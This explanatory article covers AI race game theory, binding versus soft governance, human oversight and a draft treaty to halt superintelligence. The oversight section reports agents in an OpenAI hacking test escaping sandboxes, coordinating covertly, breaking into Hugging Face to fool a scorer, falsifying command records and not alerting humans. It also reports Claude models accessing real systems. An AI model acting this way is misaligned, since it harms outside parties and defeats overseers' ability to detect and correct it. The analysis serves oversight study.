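# Hard and soft ways of coordinating AI development: bans, binding control, disclosure, review and balance of power

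## What hard control, prohibition and soft coordination mean

Coordination of AI development is the effort by governments, companies and campaigners to agree on how fast developers build the most capable AI systems, what precautions they take, and whether they build certain systems at all. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, and superintelligence, which is AI that would far exceed human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier models and compete hard with one another.

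Proposals differ a good deal in severity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe two of the best known, both from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. In March 2023 it asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for six months. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public backs it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, start from a milder approach, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026. He argued for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it, so that safety research can catch up. Others would leave the speed of development alone and ask only for public records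 and outside examination.

### Why developers might need to coordinate

Testing a system thoroughly, or delaying its release until the tests come out well, takes time and money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described how competition can reduce this investment. If one company cuts its safety work and gets ahead, its rivals cut back too. They all end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. The researchers think drug makers, who also profit from reaching the market early, avoid this spiral mainly because regulation, liability and customers already penalize unsafe products. The argument applies only if coming first brings a real advantage. Askell and colleagues grant that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle.

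*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models the problem as a two-player game. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can stand in for people on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop it carefully or fast. The country that develops it first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If one is careful and the other fast, the careful country's chance is x, below one half. If either goes fast, both bear a loss c, which stands for misuse, loss of control over the system, or conflict between great powers.

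This example uses invented values of A = 10, B = 2, x = 1/4 and c = 1. Each cell gives Country 1's expected payoff, then Country 2's.

| Shared loss c = 1 | Country 2 careful | Country 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 fast** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by going fast, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the other is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if the other is fast. Both therefore go fast and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful is worth little because each side gains by breaking it, even when it is sure the other will keep its promise.

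Now raise the shared loss to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Shared loss c = 3 | Country 2 careful | Country 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1 fast** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Going fast against a careful rival now yields 5, less than the 6 from also being careful. Going fast is still the better choice against a fast rival. Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each country prefers care if it is sure enough that the other will be careful too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, stag hunt or trust dilemma. In the RAND model, the problem becomes an assurance game when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected prize from speeding up against a careful rival, which is 2 with the numbers above.

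To restrain itself, a country must be confident enough that the other is being careful, and the required confidence equals the racing prize divided by the shared loss, c. With the same numbers as before, that is at least two-thirds when c = 3 and one-quarter when c = 8. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) rests much of its case for restraint on the fact that a larger shared loss lowers the required confidence. It argues that a race to superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive attack by a rival, end in loss of control, or give a few people the means to overthrow their own government. With dangers that large, verification (checking that the other party is keeping an agreement) could be far from perfect and still support a deal.

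Much then depends on how bad governments think the loss would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule of thumb for a similar game. If catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning is good, its probability must reach 50 percent before mutual restraint becomes stable. If it would be nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough. A reader objected that leaders who hope superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning very highly, which raises the threshold. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that governments may also see falling behind as a certain and immediate disaster and an AI catastrophe as distant and uncertain, in which case they will race.

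Roussel and colleagues let one state be stronger than the other in their model, which adds a case that the symmetric game lacks. In this case, the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. For two equally strong states, a winner-takes-all prize, little technical uncertainty and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from racing, their formulas give an assurance game once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. They believe that governments' perception of the danger is rising, but some of their evidence is out of date. For example, they cite an American executive order of October 2023 that made developers share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute.

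Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any moment, which fits a race lasting years better than a single choice does. No government intervenes, and safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the disaster rate is low, the firms cannot sustain joint restraint. If it is high, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, but joint restraint still is. At rates in between, either can be an equilibrium, so two identical industries might behave in opposite ways. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as strongly as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. The middle range then runs from 0.5 to 1 on their scale of disaster rates. If safety advances at nine-tenths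 of top speed, the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

Some races benefit everyone outside them. Askell and colleagues point out that companies would like to end price wars, and that antitrust law exists partly to stop them from doing so. Fudenberg and Koh record a related suspicion among critics of pacing, that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. AI development also probably involves more than one kind of game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, shared safety practices may need little more than assurance that others will adopt them too, while limits on capability need something that changes the payoffs.

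### Three regimes and two questions

Hard control means binding rules enforced by an authority that can refuse, limit or stop development and punish breaches. An example would be a licensing office that had to approve every very large training run. A prohibition bans everyone from developing a certain kind of AI system, or from a certain activity, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Soft coordination works through disclosure, shared standards, dispersed power, and review by people who do not answer to the developer. No authority decides what developers may build. Supporters of soft coordination place great value on traceability, the ability of outsiders to establish what a developer built, what resources it used, and what went wrong.

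The words "hard" and "soft" tend to run two questions together: how binding a rule is, and how much it restricts.

| | Restricts little | Restricts a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | A statutory duty to report serious incidents | A statute that bans superintelligence |
| **Binding only politically or by reputation** | A declaration of shared concern | A voluntary pause in training |

The 2023 pause letter asked for a drastic restriction but had no legal force, so a developer who ignored it risked only some criticism. A reporting statute doesn't stop anyone from building anything, but a company that ignores it breaks the law. Lawyers call legally binding obligations "hard law" and use "soft law" for declarations, codes and pledges that bind only politically or by reputation. Soft coordination can rest on either. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) distinguishes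 five dimensions of the subject, which are the strength of monitoring and enforcement, centralisation, adaptability, private or shared leadership, and breadth of concern. Schiff adds that these are intertwined in practice.

Political scientists who study international law measure how binding a rule is on three scales. The first is obligation, the extent to which a rule legally commits those it covers. The European Union's AI Act scores high because it is mandatory in every member state, while the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic AI risks in 2023, is not binding. The second is precision, how exactly a rule defines the conduct it requires. A ban on superintelligence would score low unless its drafters defined the term, which Roussel and colleagues concede has no agreed definition. The third is delegation, the authority a rule gives third parties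 to interpret, apply and enforce it. The AI Act created an AI Office, which Schiff uses as an example of centralised governance.

Hard law in the full sense is legally binding, precise, and backed by a third party such as a tribunal. Most international agreements fall somewhere short of that, often because states prefer it. Softer agreements are easier to reach, take away less sovereignty, and leave room for revision when nobody yet knows whether a rule will still make sense in five years. But they are less credible, because a party can abandon a vague pledge more easily than a precise obligation backed by a tribunal.

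### When a party keeps to a rule

A simple condition captures most of what makes a rule hold. A party complies when

p × L ≥ G,

where p is the chance that others detect a breach, L is the loss the party then suffers, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. The figures below are invented. They describe a company that is considering a secret training run.

| Invented case | p | L | p × L | G | Result |
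|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor records, modest fine | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | Breaks the rule |
| Better traceability | 40% | $1 billion | $400 million | $300 million | Complies |
| Heavier penalty | 10% | $4 billion | $400 million | $300 million | Complies |
| Both, with a huge prize | 40% | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | $20 billion | Breaks the rule |

Traceability raises p and penalties raise L. Either can be enough when the gain is modest, but both together fail when the gain is large enough. In the last row, even certain detection would not deter the company, because it would pay $4 billion to make $20 billion. A heavy penalty also achieves little when p is near zero, because, as Abraham and colleagues observe, punishment works only if countries can detect that a rival has stopped cooperating.

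The threat of a race can deter firms in place of a fine. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever after either departs. But when firms can keep a new model internal before deploying it, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival detects this and responds. If the risk is high, pacing survives any such delay. At middling levels of risk, it survives only if the delay stays below a certain length, and at low levels any delay ends it.

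Scholars disagree about how high p can go in AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists the obstacles: developers can train systems covertly and copy a model's weights (its learned parameters), researchers may not recognise a dangerous capability until it exists, and no global authority can enforce an agreement. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which rival states could observe from outside. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power. Inspection also carries a risk, since it may reveal more to a rival than whether a state is complying.

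*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, found that openness can increase the risk of disaster. Each team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. For two teams that consider losing as bad as disaster, with capability and caution on the same scale, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. The teams choose only once, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. This is why observation acts as a deterrent in their model but tempts teams to cut precautions in the earlier one.

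The gain G also depends on the payoffs. In the first payoff table, a country that breaks an agreement while its rival keeps it goes from 6 to 7. In the second, it drops from 6 to 5, so G is negative and no penalty is needed. If the country believes its rival is already cheating, G is 2 in both tables. When governments fear catastrophe enough, verification is therefore useful mainly for reassuring each country that the other is complying, and the case for an authority that punishes violations weakens. Supporters of hard control have to doubt either that governments see the danger this way or that they will continue to.

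A penalty imposed afterwards does not undo an irreversible harm. The condition covers a party's incentives, but a party can misjudge them, or gamble and lose, and everyone then suffers the harm. Askell and colleagues add that courts can hold a company liable only if the accident falls short of catastrophe and they can still enforce a judgment. They conclude that if AI progress comes in sudden jumps, safeguards that operate in advance may work better than liability and market pressure. Their two examples are industry self-regulation, at the soft end of the range, and international oversight, at the hard end.

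### Early and late control

Setting safeguards in advance requires knowing what to guard against. Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but too little is known about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem decades ago, and Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* applies it to AI.

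People who want binding limits soon and people who would rather wait both draw on Collingridge's dilemma. The first group stresses that a technology is hard to control once society depends on it. Katzke and Futerman, for instance, think superintelligence is far easier to control than AI in general because no economy depends on it yet. The second group stresses that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, which the EU's AI Act illustrates. European officials had worked on AI for some years when generative AI became popular in late 2022, and by Schiff's account it largely took them by surprise. They had to adapt their approach quickly.

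Collingridge advised worrying less about prediction and keeping decisions flexible or reversible. The AI Act partly follows this advice by allowing updates to its lists of prohibited and high-risk practices. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* warns that this approach may come too late to prevent harm. A pause with a fixed end looks attractive when judged by reversibility, because developers can resume. Releasing a system that nobody can later switch off looks very bad. But a pause can also have an irreversible effect if a rival that never joined it uses the time to gain a lead that the others cannot overcome.

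## Human oversight: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and AI-led research

Every way of coordinating AI development, from a ban to a voluntary code, assumes that developers can control their own systems. Human oversight means that people can understand, correct and stop what an AI system does, in practice and not only on paper. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out. (An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer.)

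### The incident of July 2026

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. The test gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". The agents ran in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, and had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and attacked outside systems. The main target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

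| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handle the July security problem do not realise how significant this is. |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent traffic crashes an internal service. Staff rebuild it, which happens to wipe the message board, and restart the tests. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board. |
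| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through them. Hugging Face locks them out on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility. |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a group of outside investigators publish separate reports. |

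Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. Staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meanwhile, nobody at OpenAI suspected the company's own tests. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the agents had reached more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's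 *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

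Most of these agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper behind the test and inferred that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. For many of them, using that flaw was impossible, since ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. In fact OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

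Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack took part, although many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few declined. The investigators scanned about 1,300 transcripts for signs of an agent alerting a human. They found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so, and none in which an agent tried.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could redact any non-public information. The investigators took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed little that mattered to their conclusions. But the scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response, and the possibility of a wider pattern. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI to explain why nobody there noticed.

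### Loss of control or contained failure

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and much of the record supports the broader view that developers are losing control of their agents. No person ordered the attack. After staff wiped the first message board, agents set up another within about a day of the tests restarting. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and by July 19 had administrator access to one of its research clusters. The attack on Hugging Face weakened early on July 12, when many agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some external process killed them, but do not know which. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack at that point.

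The incident can also be read as a contained failure under unusual conditions. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI had run the agents without the safeguards in its public products, in a test that rewards breaking into systems. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it improved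 its monitoring for the investigation.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found milder incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, so they did not have to escape from anything. They mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, they obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of the report had not noticed anything.

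The oldest of the three models involved, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a fault in how the model itself is disposed to act. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more weight on the models' behaviour. It said that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

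The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days in July do not establish an industry pattern. But The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents clearly violating the intentions of their developers and users. The evidence is therefore stronger for a pattern of agents overstepping their instructions than for a pattern of serious break-ins.

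"General loss of control" overstates what happened in July, because OpenAI had left known safeguards off and its staff began stopping the test runs on the day they received an alert. But the small amount of damage is not very reassuring. The damage was small largely because the agents were looking for clues about a scorer, and OpenAI's staff did nothing to limit it during the attack.

### AI systems that do AI research

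Agents also do a growing share of the ordinary work at AI companies, including the research that produces the next generation of models. If AI systems did all of that research, the result would be full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

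In September, Anthropic added a measure of AI's role in research as a whole in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and grouped them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated it.

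By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervised. It did none of the measured tasks fully autonomously. Claude rated its own role, so any consistent bias in its ratings would directly affect the 26 percent figure.

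Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. An earlier version of the policy required the company to upgrade its safeguards when it reached certain thresholds. In August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, it said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders cannot easily check such a judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

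People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. In one experiment, Claude agents spent a combined 800 hours on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

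Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged that Anthropic's best model in April proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models proposed a better step only about 20 percent of the time. In early 2026, human direction still contributed a good deal to the research, at least when the researcher was right.

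### What people still check

Oversight is formal when someone has the right to approve or stop an action. It is effective when that person would notice a serious error in time, understand it, and stop it. An engineer who signs off on code she has had no time to read provides only formal oversight.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chat service. The tool can therefore catch bugs that people miss, though it would have missed most of the bugs in this test.

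People see even less of what agents do inside Anthropic. Its systems check agents' actions before they happen, and in August they blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, IT之家 reports. Other monitors review finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. If the monitors rank the transcripts well, those 50 may be the right ones to read, but the reviewers can't easily tell if the ranking is wrong because they don't see the transcripts it left out.

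False alarms make the job harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents take a billion actions in a month and 1,000 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 99 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would produce 990 true alarms and about a million false ones. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Anthropic's staff made a mistake of this kind with training environments, the automatically scored practice tasks its models learn from. Some of these tasks rewarded cheating. Automated monitors flagged them, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

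The investigation at OpenAI ran into the same difficulty. Many of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators had AI agents analyse them, and the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. The agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They add that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

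### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,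 training, authority and support.

A system counts as "high-risk" mainly because of its purpose. The category covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes, including hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, policing and assisting judges. The Act sets separate obligations for frontier models. The list does not include agents that write code for the next model inside an AI company or models in internal hacking tests, so Article 14 did not apply to the July incidents. The European Commission has reportedly still asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

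Even where Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A hospital or bank could appoint trained people, give them a stop button, and still not know whether they would press it at the right moment.

### Whether overseers catch machine errors

Experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans on a standard scale, with suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans.

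| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. These were specialists looking at one image at a time, which is much easier than following a thousand agents.

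Overseers can also miss problems because an automated monitor fails to flag them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, these students responded 59 percent of the time, although the instruments showed it clearly. Students without the aid responded to 97 percent of the same events. The result is directly relevant to companies that review only what their monitors flag. However, the students were not professionals, and an aid can still improve results overall if it catches enough events that people alone would miss.

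### Better tools, more staff and their limits

The best argument that companies can strengthen oversight is that much of what went wrong in 2026 had ordinary remedies. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic built a system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they set it, since impossible tasks led to much of the trouble at OpenAI.

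Sceptics reply that such measures fail as agents become faster and more numerous. The July attack took days to develop, so a 30-minute response would have been quick enough if anyone had received an alert. Speed could become the main problem, however, because the agents organised themselves quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the new board, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages.

The monitors also depend on records that agents may learn to falsify. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had altered the record of what a command did. These were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. A model may also learn to keep its real reasoning out of its chain of thought if developers reward or penalise what it writes there. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training models this way, but found that it had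 done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs.

The objection about scale has the most evidence behind it. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems and staff could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. The solution included pausing new work as well as adding reviewers and improving software. A company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause its development of frontier models if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

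## A draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence

A treaty could in principle stop every developer at once, so that nobody loses ground by slowing down alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of one, with fifteen articles and a commentary. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters add that they are not policymakers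 and know little international law.

### Why the drafters want a halt

Automated training sets the billions of numerical weights that determine an AI's behaviour, and nobody can reliably predict from them what the AI will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues therefore doubt that developers will solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that fit human interests, before someone builds superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

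The drafters do not try to prove this in full, but they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far smaller risks. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, and much of the case for a halt depends on them. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand has far less reason to accept restrictions that might last for decades.

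The drafters assume that nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they want a limit well below the level they expect to be dangerous. They also think the halt must cover every country, because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

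### Who would decide

Countries that join the treaty form a coalition under an Executive Council, which acts by consensus and at first has two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and updates technical definitions day to day, and either Council member can veto its decisions. The body's director-general can change the compute limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Other members can recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore. Joining still has a practical benefit, because only members may own or make AI chips in quantity, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone else.

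Article I prohibits the development and deployment of superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that definition to a system that does not exist yet, so the treaty sets more precise limits on training compute and presumes that anyone who breaks them without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

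### Limits on training

The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs during training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP (below the "Monitored Threshold") | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") | Prohibited |
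| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP (the "Strict Post-training Threshold") | Prohibited |

Post-training is further training of a model after its main training run, and the draft counts any new training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. In the monitored band, a developer must show the Technical Body all its code and data and may use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body can pause a run that produces worrying behaviour. It can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

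These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the training limit. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban. The drafters set the limits low to leave a margin for better algorithms, which achieve more with the same compute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models, but its lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

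### Registration, and an example

The draft measures computing clusters against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find all such clusters, move them where necessary, and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners keep their property, but those with small clusters may have to house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips. Seven include on-site inspectors,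 but only this draft requires owners to bring their chips together in monitored facilities.

The registration threshold should be low enough that an unregistered cluster cannot easily reach the training limit. The time it needs is

training limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation).

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion on the less precise 8-bit numbers that developers can also use for training. The draft assumes 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips do useful work at half their top speed. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations a second. They would need about 63 million seconds, or two years, to perform 10²⁴ operations. With 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, they would need about four years.

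The same cluster would reach the monitored threshold in 7.3 days and the post-training limit in 73 days. Sixteen chips are therefore poorly suited to training a prohibited model from scratch, but someone could use them to modify an existing model beyond the post-training limit.

The next table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters. It also gives the drafters' target dates for registration and their view of which methods would help foreign verifiers.

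| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration | Satellites | Electricity data | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some help | Little use | Useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Little use | Little use | Useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little use | Little use | Some help |

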